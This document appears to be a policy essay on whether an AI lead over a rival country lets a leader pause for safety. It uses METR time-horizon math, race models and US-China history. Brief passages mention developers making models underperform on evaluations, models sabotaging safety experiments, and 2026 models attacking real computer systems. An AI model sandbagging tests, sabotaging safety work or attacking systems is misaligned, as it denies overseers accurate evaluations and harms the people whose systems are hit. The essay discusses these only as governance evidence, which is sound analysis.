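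In practice, the rival can keep copying for a while, because it hasn't yet absorbed everything the leader has built. Suppose it is eight months behind and, by copying, can advance at full speed until it is three months behind the leader's best model. After that, it has to do its own research at half speed. In a six-month pause, it would gain five months by copying and half a month through its own research, so the lead would shrink by 5.5 months, only slightly less than the six that simple subtraction gives. A ten-month pause would shrink the lead by 7.5 months. The rival would need 11 months to catch up instead of eight.

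The numbers are invented, but they show that a leader can't count on a short pause using up much less lead than the length of the pause. The difference is larger if the pause is long or begins when the rival has already copied nearly everything it can.

Theft could make a pause use up much more of a country's lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. If an American company trains such a system soon, they think China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. If the leader trains the system and then pauses to study it, one theft could therefore wipe out the whole lead, however many months it had been. Pausing before training avoids this risk because there is nothing new for the rival to steal.

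### Turning months into capability

METR's time horizon can be used to estimate the difference between two sides' models from a lead in months. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate for METR that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, a side with a lead of *L* months has models with a time horizon 2^(*L*/3.6) times as long as the other side's.

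The best public models reach about 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. The last column of the table uses that figure for the leader.

| Lead | Leader's time horizon as a multiple of the rival's | Rival's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 18 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | 100 | 16 minutes |

A government could also use the formula to choose its reserve. To stay ahead by a factor of *F*, it needs 3.6 × log₂*F* months of lead, or 3.6 months for a factor of two and 8.4 months for a factor of five. A six-month stop with a twofold reserve would need a lead of 9.6 months.

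These figures are only an illustration, partly because the time horizon of any one model is very uncertain. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, a difference of more than a year of progress at the current pace. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both.

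The doubling time is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% error either way would still matter for a long lead. A 12-month lead could mean a time horizon 8 to 13 times as long, and a 24-month lead one 67 to 170 times as long.

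The pace has also changed. METR's long-run estimate in January was one doubling every six to seven months. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal a factor of about 1.9 instead of 3.2. A reserve that looked small under the old trend could therefore be comfortable under the new one, though it could look small again if progress slowed.

Even with a correct factor, we wouldn't know how much better one model is than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units like those on a thermometer, so nobody can say whether one improvement is twice as large as another.

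The tasks also cover only a small part of what governments care about. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to use a computer by looking at the screen. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Safety research needs this kind of judgement, so a tenfold advantage on software tasks might speed it up much less than tenfold.

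Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths estimated from METR's measure with those in AI companies' records of real work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times the lengths in OpenAI's records and 41 times those in Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because models have improved more slowly at real work than the estimates imply. Constant ratios would cancel out in a comparison between a leader and its rival, but if the gap is growing, each month of lead is worth less than the table suggests.

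### A rival that can cut corners

A rival that sees the leader slow down may take fewer precautions in order to win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the report behind their 2016 paper.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, so full precautions offset one unit of capability. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that team. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

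When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. Armstrong and colleagues state this without a full derivation, but the steps are short:

1. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The second team starts Δ behind, so it can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ.
2. If it does that, its chance of success is just under *s* − Δ, and so is the value it can expect.
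3. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the second team values that success at 1 − *e*. It can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
4. Cutting corners pays if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.
5. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/*e*, or to 1 if that is smaller, without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

Suppose full precautions take 12 months and enmity is 0.5. A six-month lead is half that time, and dividing 0.5 by the enmity of 0.5 gives 1, so the leader can take every precaution. Its rival could win only by taking less than half of them, which would give it less than a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. Letting a fully safe leader win is worth half as much to the rival as winning safely itself, so it has no reason to skip precautions. A two-month lead is a sixth of the 12 months, and dividing that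 by 0.5 gives a third. The leader can then take only a third of the precautions, which in the model means a two-in-three chance of disaster.

| Lead, if full precautions cost 12 months | Safety at enmity 0.25 | Safety at enmity 0.5 | Safety at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 months | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 6 months | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 9 months | 100% | 100% | 75% |
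| 12 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the model, the lead needed for full safety is the time the precautions take multiplied by the enmity. If the precautions take 12 months, the leader would need a 12-month lead by simple subtraction. At an enmity of 0.5, a six-month lead is enough in the model, because the rival also fears a disaster and spends some of its own time on safety. Halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging their projects.

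The result depends heavily on whether the rival understands the danger. If the rival believed the risk was half as great as it is, it would think that half the precautions gave it a 75% chance of success. That is better than the 0.5 it expects from letting the leader win, so a six-month lead would no longer deter it, and the leader would need the full 12 months.

The formula also gives the safest of several possible outcomes. Armstrong and colleagues imagine each team cutting its precautions slightly in response to the other. If both teams start with full precautions, they stop cutting at Δ/*e*. But if the rival starts with none, the leader can take precautions of only Δ and still win, so a six-month lead would allow half of full safety.

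The model makes several other equally strong assumptions. It assumes that there is one race with one winner, that the same precautions set every team back equally, and that the last month of precautions reduces the risk as much as the first. Each team's capability is fixed, so no team can copy another or catch up during a pause. Teams also have to behave as the theory predicts. In the model, a wider gap gives the follower less reason to gamble, but in the simplified race described earlier, people who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

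When each team knows only its own capability, its choice of safety level no longer depends on the lead. With *n* teams and an enmity of *e*, a team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. For two teams and an enmity of 0.5, this is *c*/1.5. Strong teams take more care because they expect to win anyway, while weak teams take more risk.

Secrecy can make the race either safer or more dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and full precautions set a team back 12 months, as before. If their capabilities can differ by up to 12 months, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster when capabilities are public and 56% when they are private. If they can differ by up to 36 months, the chances are 16% when public and 8% when private. With this wider range, the more capable team is unlikely to be weak enough to take risks when capabilities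 are private, but when they are public, it still takes risks whenever the other team is close. The chance of disaster is lowest when no team knows even its own capability.

For outsiders to check its rule for slowing down, a government would have to publish its estimate of the lead. This carries some risk, because a rival that learns it is only two months behind also learns how few precautions it would have to drop to win.

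### Which months are worth most

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how long a pause should be from the point of view of people alive today. The main harm he counts from waiting is the roughly 170,000 deaths each day, many of which a successful superintelligence might prevent, rather than a lost lead. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill them. Launching it at once therefore raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

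That comparison leaves out the option of waiting until the system is safer. Bostrom adds this option by assuming that the pace of safety research changes over time. Progress is moderate before anyone has AGI. Once a system exists, researchers can study it directly and use it to help them, so progress is very rapid for weeks or months and still fast for about another year. It then returns to its earlier pace for several years and finally slows to almost nothing.

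Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause often lasts months or a few years. In some cases he would speed up the early stage to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. Greenblatt and Larsen want a late pause for a similar reason.

If Bostrom's stages are about right, a leader would need to stop for somewhat more than a year to get all of the rapid progress. That would use up nearly all of a lead at the lower end of the one-to-two-year range that Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic use, or outlast it. A leader with only six months would still get the most productive part. But Bostrom assumes the length of each stage, and these timing models have a single decision-maker and no rival that might catch up.

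Lifland's estimates for the plans in *AI 2040* also put much of the benefit in the first few weeks of delay, with later years adding less. Going from the plan that takes two to three years to the one that takes about six adds 22 percentage points to the chance of avoiding a takeover, or roughly six for each extra year. A survey of many researchers on how much each added year would reduce the risk would be a better basis for choosing a lead size than one forecaster's guesses.

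Bostrom also models a pause with no fixed length. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by a fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail the test. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This works better than launching on a date set in advance, but a leader using this approach can't know how much lead it will need. It would have to plan for a bad run of tests or decide what to do once it had used up all its lead except the reserve.

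People who care about future generations may want to wait much longer than Bostrom's models recommend. He sets those generations aside in this paper but notes that very long delays can in theory be best if future lives count and the delays reduce the risk of extinction.

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work may also move to less careful developers or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast once it ends. A leader that kept buying chips during the pause could regain some of its lead then, but it would be advancing at the speed the pause was meant to prevent.

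## The objection that a lead without exit criteria never leads to caution

Critics of the lead argument expect that a leader would never pause, even if it knew exactly how much of its lead a pause would use up. If advocates want a lead for the sake of safety but don't say when they would use it to slow down, they give governments a reason to race without giving them a reason to stop.

The objection makes two claims. The first is that nobody can test the argument. If the United States got 20 months ahead and its developers carried on at full speed, an advocate who had named no figure could say that 20 months wasn't enough, that the models weren't dangerous yet, or that China was closer than it looked. Any of these might be true, but the advocate could have said the same at ten months or at 40, so no event could show that the United States had a large enough lead and failed to use it.

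The other claim is that the argument for building a lead never leads to caution, because it supports continuing however large the lead is. If the country is three months ahead, officials will say that a delay would let China pass, and if it is 20 months ahead, they will say that another year at full speed would make a later delay safer.

Either claim could be true without the other. A government might slow down without having said it would, or publish a precise rule and then ignore it.

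### What the critics say in print

None of the critics makes the whole objection. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, comes closest to saying that nobody can test the argument. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Branwen asks people who want to beat China to AGI what they would do with the year or two before China caught up. They might hack Chinese AI projects, seek United Nations approval for air strikes, sell China a licence, or just enjoy fast economic growth until the lead ran out. Branwen wants them to say which, and calls their public proposals "not even wrong", a scientists' phrase for ideas too vague to be proved wrong. Branwen thinks asking the AGIs for a plan wouldn't help if people were unwilling to carry out any plan that could work.

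Branwen's list doesn't include slowing down for safety, and people who want to use a lead for safety work do have an answer to "then what?" But if they don't say when that work would start, their answer is nearly as vague as the ones Branwen criticizes.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to dangerous AI development, treats the missing details as research questions. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's researchers ask how to measure the American lead, which warning signs the leaders of a national AI project should look for, and who would have the authority to abandon the race. They don't say these questions are unanswerable, but they think a country in a race would struggle to stop for as long as the hardest safety problems might require.

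The best support for the claim that a large lead doesn't produce caution comes from a commentary on a different subject, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025). Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts ten miles from it, should run as fast as possible. Two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the closer the United States and China are, the more sense a truce makes.

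They add that an AI race may have "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the one before. A country whose AI is 5% better than its rival's might gain 5% of world output, and one whose AI is 10% better might gain 20%, so the second step would be worth three times as much as the first. A country in such a race should try harder the further ahead it gets, but advocates of using a lead for caution want it to slow down.

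However, running is harmless in this example, so resting would be a pointless risk. At ten minutes a mile, the runner near the finish needs five minutes and the opponent needs 100, so the leader could rest for an hour and a half and still win. If running too fast might kill both runners, resting would be the obvious choice, and advocates of spending a lead think AI is like that.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, find a different problem with a large lead. They accept two assumptions that people use to justify racing: that superintelligence would let the first country to build it defeat any other, and that governments know this. A country about to fall hopelessly behind would then have good reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories while it still could. It might hold back if it didn't understand the stakes, but Katzke and Futerman argue that it then wouldn't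 be racing. It might also hold back if it couldn't see how far the leader had got, but they think this is unlikely because a project that size would be too hard to hide. The remaining possibility is that it thinks it can still win. That would mean a close race, in which the safety buffer "would be completely absent".

If they are right, any lead large enough to let the leader slow down also invites a war. But their argument is a stronger objection to keeping a large lead than to giving it up by slowing down. A rival that can see the gap closing month by month has less reason to attack, provided it believes that the leader won't race ahead again.

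Tegmark makes a more basic objection in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), his essay against Amodei's entente. He argues that people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so everyone would lose, whichever country built it first. Published exit criteria would satisfy him only if they stopped the leader before it reached AGI.

### Why a small lead and a large lead can't both be too costly to spend

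The claim that democracies would never slow down, however large their lead, combines two arguments that usually need opposite assumptions. The argument that a small lead is too valuable to use up assumes that the first few months of a lead matter most, while the same argument about a large lead assumes that the later months matter most, as they do in a race with momentum.

The table shows, in invented units, how much a leader would lose by pausing for six months under each assumption. Suppose the safety work done during the pause is worth 4 units.

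| Lead before the pause | Cost if later months are worth more | Cost if later months are worth less |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 8 |
| 12 months | 3 | 3 |
| 18 months | 5 | 2 |
| 24 months | 7 | 1 |

A pause is worthwhile at some leads whether later months are worth more or less than earlier ones. If they are worth more, the leader should pause when it is six or 12 months ahead and keep going when it is 18 or 24 months ahead. If they are worth less, it should keep going at six months and pause at 12, 18 or 24.

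A leading government would never pause if it thought every month of lead, early or late, was worth more than the safety work. Exit criteria wouldn't help much in that case, because the government doesn't want to be cautious. It might also never pause if its officials changed their view of which months matter most as the lead grew. They could favor the early months when the lead is six months and the later ones when it is 24. A rule written in advance would help in this second case by holding officials to one view of what a lead is worth.

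Donald Trump complained that critics wanted to stop American progress because the country was so far ahead. His complaint is the clearest example of an official treating a large lead as a reason to carry on. He didn't say how the same reasoning would apply to a small lead.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, doubt that a leader can keep extending its lead. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It kept its methods secret, but rivals knew the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson therefore think racing ahead can speed up the follower. They accept that some technologies spread to rivals much more slowly. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the finest chip patterns have lasted for decades, because these technologies depend on factories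 and on skills that are hard to write down.

If AI models leak as fast as o1 did, officials might never have to decide whether to give up a two-year lead. Arbel and Tokson want the government to weigh the benefits of a lead against its drawbacks, as it does with other technologies. They object to treating a modest benefit as something the country must have whatever the consequences. Their approach would let a government decide that six months of safety work was worth more than six months of lead, which it could not do if it put dominance above everything else.

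### Sullivan's target with no upper size

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known example of a lead target with no upper limit. In a September 2022 speech, he said of certain technologies that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). His examples were advanced logic and memory chips, not AI models.

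Sullivan was replacing a policy that limited how large a lead the United States needed. Under what he called a "sliding scale", the country had to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". Officials could check whether it had that lead and, if it was four generations ahead, allow companies to sell China somewhat better chips. Under the 2022 policy, a four-generation lead is better than a two-generation one, and no lead would be large enough to justify relaxing the restrictions.

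This is a reasonable way to run export controls, since keeping a chip from China doesn't make American AI more dangerous. The same goal would be much riskier as a guide to how fast American companies should develop AI, because every month of safety work would count as a loss. Sullivan didn't propose it for that purpose, and he didn't promise in the speech that the United States would slow down once it was far enough ahead. So the objection applies only to people who share his goal and also say that the lead is for safety.

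American policy has not set an upper limit on the lead since then. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Arbel and Tokson quote, aims for "global dominance". They also quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who ordered military systems to adopt AI quickly and said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth has left out a stopping condition and has also decided in advance to accept the risks of imperfect alignment, whatever the size of the lead.

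Sullivan has since moved away from a single measure of who is ahead. In his Foreign Affairs essay *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) writes that the contest with China "has no end date" and that American success should include manufacturing, military innovation and a stable relationship with Beijing. He does not specify a lead in months. He also says there is "no mechanical formula or algorithm" for balancing competition with cooperation, so officials will have to find the balance by trial and error.

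### Would a published threshold help rivals?

Advocates could defend their vagueness by saying that a published threshold would help China plan when to speed up. If Beijing knew that American developers would stop at a certain point, it could save money and chips for that moment and try to overtake them during the pause.

This would matter only if China weren't already going as fast as it could. The fast-follow strategy that Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post attributes to China suggests that it could speed up if it saw a chance to win. But China wouldn't need a published rule to know that its rival had stopped, because a national pause would involve thousands of employees and several large companies and would be hard to keep secret for more than a few weeks.

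A published rule might give a rival more to gain by hiding its progress. Suppose the rule tells American developers to pause when they are 12 months ahead and resume when the lead falls to four months. A Chinese developer could keep its best model secret, or make it do badly on tests, so that the pause started early and ended late. MIRI's researchers warn in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that developers may deliberately underperform on evaluations, and that nobody knows how to establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. This is a strong reason not to publish a rule that depends only on the measured lead.

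A confidential rule would avoid both problems. The government could give the rule to a congressional committee and an inspector general, who would check whether officials followed it. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the rule and some random characters. The code would reveal nothing about the threshold, but when the government released the rule years later, anyone could use the code to confirm that the rule had not been changed. A government that needs to keep its threshold secret can therefore still set one.

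Secrecy would still have a drawback, because China couldn't respond to a promise it didn't know about. Katzke and Futerman model the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint if the other is restrained too. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, a country can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine. The payoffs are made up, but if they are roughly right, even a modest increase in trust could stop the race. A conditional promise might provide that trust, but only if it were public.

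An evidence-based condition is easier to publish. For example, developers might promise to pause if they catch a model sabotaging safety experiments. A rival that reads this promise doesn't learn how far ahead the leader is, and can't tell when the pause will come unless it can see the leader's test results. The rival could also adopt the same rule, which would make everyone safer.

Tegmark similarly argues that a company claiming to have a secret plan for controlling AGI must be lying, because if it lost the race it would want the winner to have the plan. But a company might have a reason to keep a control method secret, since the method might also reveal something about how to build better models. His reasoning is a good argument for disclosing a stopping condition based on evidence, but not for disclosing a lead size, because a leader gains nothing by telling its rival how far its lead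 must shrink before it starts racing again.

### Waiting for evidence that doesn't exist yet

Another defence is that nobody can choose the right moment to slow down in advance, because it will depend on evidence that nobody has yet. Sullivan made a similar argument about AI rules in general in a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He thought the government should prepare rules and tools and decide later when to use them, since no one knew where the technology was going or how fast.

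This is a good reason not to name a date, but it does less to justify not naming the evidence. A drug regulator doesn't know whether a new drug will pass its trials, but it can decide beforehand what counts as passing. Tegmark wants AGI to meet numerical safety standards of this kind, like the one for jet engines, which he says must fail less than once in a million hours. Nobody knows how to calculate such a figure for AGI, so his rule would stop its development until somebody worked it out. He would accept a wait of a couple of decades. Most advocates of a lead wouldn't, but an outsider could at least tell whether a government was following his rule.

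Less demanding conditions are possible. MIRI's researchers suggest that if developers can't make models resist jailbreaks, the tricks used to get around safeguards, they will probably also fail to give models more complicated safety properties. A government could turn this into a rule that bars a company from training a more capable model if outside testers can still jailbreak its best one within a day, after the company has had six months to fix it. Officials could write that rule now without predicting when or whether it would apply.

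Sullivan admitted on the podcast that waiting also has a drawback, because Congress usually acts on complicated subjects only after real harm, such as a catastrophe or a series of smaller shocks. The country would therefore be "playing catchup", he said. Demonstrations of what models could do had impressed him, but he didn't expect them to be enough to make Congress act. If he is right, a government that waits for convincing evidence before writing a rule probably won't finish it before the danger arrives.

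Racing may also delay the evidence that would justify slowing down. MIRI's researchers argue that people need to move slowly to notice problems as well as to solve them, so racing "sets us up to solve only the easiest problems". A developer that trains a new model every three months has little time to find out what was wrong with the last one. Officials could then see no reason to slow down, partly because developers had moved too fast to notice the problems.

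### Advocates who do give numbers

The objection is wrong about some advocates. Aschenbrenner specified a healthy lead and gave an example of a delay, and Greenblatt and Larsen named a capability at which to pause. Anthropic's scaling policy commits the company to delay in one situation that depends on its lead. The objection applies better to Anthropic's policy paper on 2028 and to the Action Plan, neither of which specifies when the leader would slow down.

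Some critics think the proposed slowdowns are too short to matter. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* accepts that Anthropic is sincere when it signals that developers may have to slow down for six to 12 months, but says the work could take 10 to 30 years of serial research, in which each step has to wait for the one before it. Adding researchers or computers shortens such work much less than advocates of slowing down hope.

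On this view, even a two-year lead is small, and better exit criteria wouldn't make the plan work. A leader could follow its rule, spend 20 months on safety and then resume with most of the work undone. Only an agreement that also stopped its rivals would give it enough time. Advocates who expect the safety work to take months therefore disagree with these critics more about how long alignment will take than about leads.

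### Other reasons to want a lead

Advocates can also answer that a lead is worth having even if nobody ever uses it to slow down. On The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan said he wanted the United States ahead because advanced AI would bring military and intelligence capabilities and new tools of economic pressure. He didn't mention gaining time to slow down. In his Foreign Affairs essay, he adds that greater technological capacity would give the United States more leverage to get agreements on managing risk. Anthropic makes a similar argument for a 12-to-24-month lead.

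A 2024 agreement provides some evidence for the leverage argument. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Anthropic later estimated that the United States was about 18 months ahead in AI at the end of that year. But the agreement didn't require either country to slow its AI development, and both had good reasons to want it whoever was ahead. The long American lead didn't prevent the agreement, but there is very little evidence here about whether it helped.

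These other benefits are a reply to people who see no point in being ahead, but they make it somewhat less likely that being ahead will make the leader careful. A government that values its lead for military and diplomatic reasons loses more if it slows down and lets the lead shrink, so each added benefit is another reason to keep going.

Sullivan answers the worry about caution differently, arguing that safety work won't slow the United States down because companies and officials adopt new technology faster when they trust it. This is plausible for testing, which is cheap, and for products that customers are nervous about, but less so for a long halt in training. And if he were right about all safety work, the country could do it without a lead, so safety would no longer be a reason to seek one.

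### What happened when the lead was long

The United States has probably been more than a year ahead of China at least twice since 2023, and it didn't slow down either time. American companies did slow down in 2026, when the lead was shorter.

| Period | American lead, by later or contemporary estimates | What Americans did |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 to spring 2024 | 14 months before a Chinese model passed GPT-4 | Developers carried on despite public calls for a pause |
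| End of 2024 | 18 months | OpenAI released o1 and announced o3; the White House told security agencies to adopt AI faster |
| July 2025 | Somewhere between months and two years | The White House published a plan to win the race |
| July to November 2026 | Roughly 3 to 9 months | OpenAI paused training twice, and Anthropic delayed its next model |

The estimate for July 2025 comes from Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), which reports that most experts thought the lead was shrinking.

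Sullivan's account of the White House directive illustrates how officials thought at the time. He told the podcast that the directive described America as ahead at the frontier, though people could debate by how much, but behind in using AI for national security, so agencies had to move faster. The directive concerned the use of AI, not the training of more powerful models, so it wasn't a decision to reject a slowdown. But the officials who wrote it had a lead and found a different measure on which the country was behind, which a government can nearly always do.

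Some people in the industry also worried about falling behind despite a long lead. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, published a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the advertisement linked to a letter about the risk of America falling behind. Trump meanwhile rescinded Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information.

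The Manhattan Project is an older case, and it should trouble anyone who relies on stated conditions. It began with a clear purpose, to get the atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* points out that the work continued after it was obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. No official had been made responsible for ending the race once the reason for it disappeared. The United States was then the only country with the bomb for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949 with the help of stolen American research.

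The comparison is imperfect because the bomb's designers didn't need to pause to keep the bomb from acting on its own, and the United States was still at war with Japan. But the case suggests that a condition is of little use unless someone has the power and the duty to act on it.

### What would be a fair test

The years 2023 and 2024 are not a fair test of whether a leader would use its lead to slow down, partly because decision-makers may not have known how long the lead was. Nobody could know that China would need 14 months to match GPT-4 until it had done so, and Anthropic gave Congress its 18-month figure after DeepSeek's R1 had already cut the lead. Even so, Goldstein and Salib write that before R1 the United States "appeared to be comfortably ahead".

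The models of the time also weren't very dangerous, and many advocates never proposed slowing down that early. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes a case for pausing late that is similar to Greenblatt and Larsen's. Someone who held that view in 2024 would have expected no slowdown. Finally, Goldstein and Salib count four American companies at the frontier before R1, so a pause by one would mainly have helped the other three.

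The evidence from those years is weak. Suppose an advocate would have given a 5% chance of a slowdown in 2024, because the models were weak, and a critic would have given 1%. Someone who started out undecided between them and then saw no slowdown should still give the advocate a 49% chance of being right. Suppose instead that the models are clearly dangerous, the lead is over a year and the government has the power to order a pause. If the advocate puts the chance of a slowdown at 80% and the critic at 10%, and none comes, the same person should give the advocate only an 18% chance of being right. An advocate who won't state any conditions for a slowdown has made no prediction, so no number of years without a slowdown would count against the advocate's view.

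The pauses of 2026 are better evidence, because by then the models had attacked real computer systems. OpenAI stopped training without being clearly ahead of its American competitors, which counts against the claim that a small lead is always too small to allow a pause. But the pauses show only that companies will stop for weeks when something has gone wrong, not that they would stop for half a year.

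They also suggest that danger matters more than the size of a lead in getting developers to slow down. No pauses occurred during the longest leads, while several occurred during a shorter lead in a more dangerous year. With so few cases, other explanations are possible, including public pressure after the attack on Hugging Face. If the pattern holds, advocates have less reason to expect a longer lead alone to bring caution, and more reason to specify what evidence of danger should lead developers to slow down.

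A fair test of this objection could come by 2028 if export controls and the crackdown on distillation push the lead past a year while AI systems take over much of AI research. Advocates would have to make specific public predictions before then. One might predict that if government tests show a lead of more than 12 months and AI systems can do most research tasks unaided, then within the next six months American developers will stop training more capable models for at least three months. If the conditions were met and no pause followed, that advocate would clearly have been wrong to expect the lead to produce caution.
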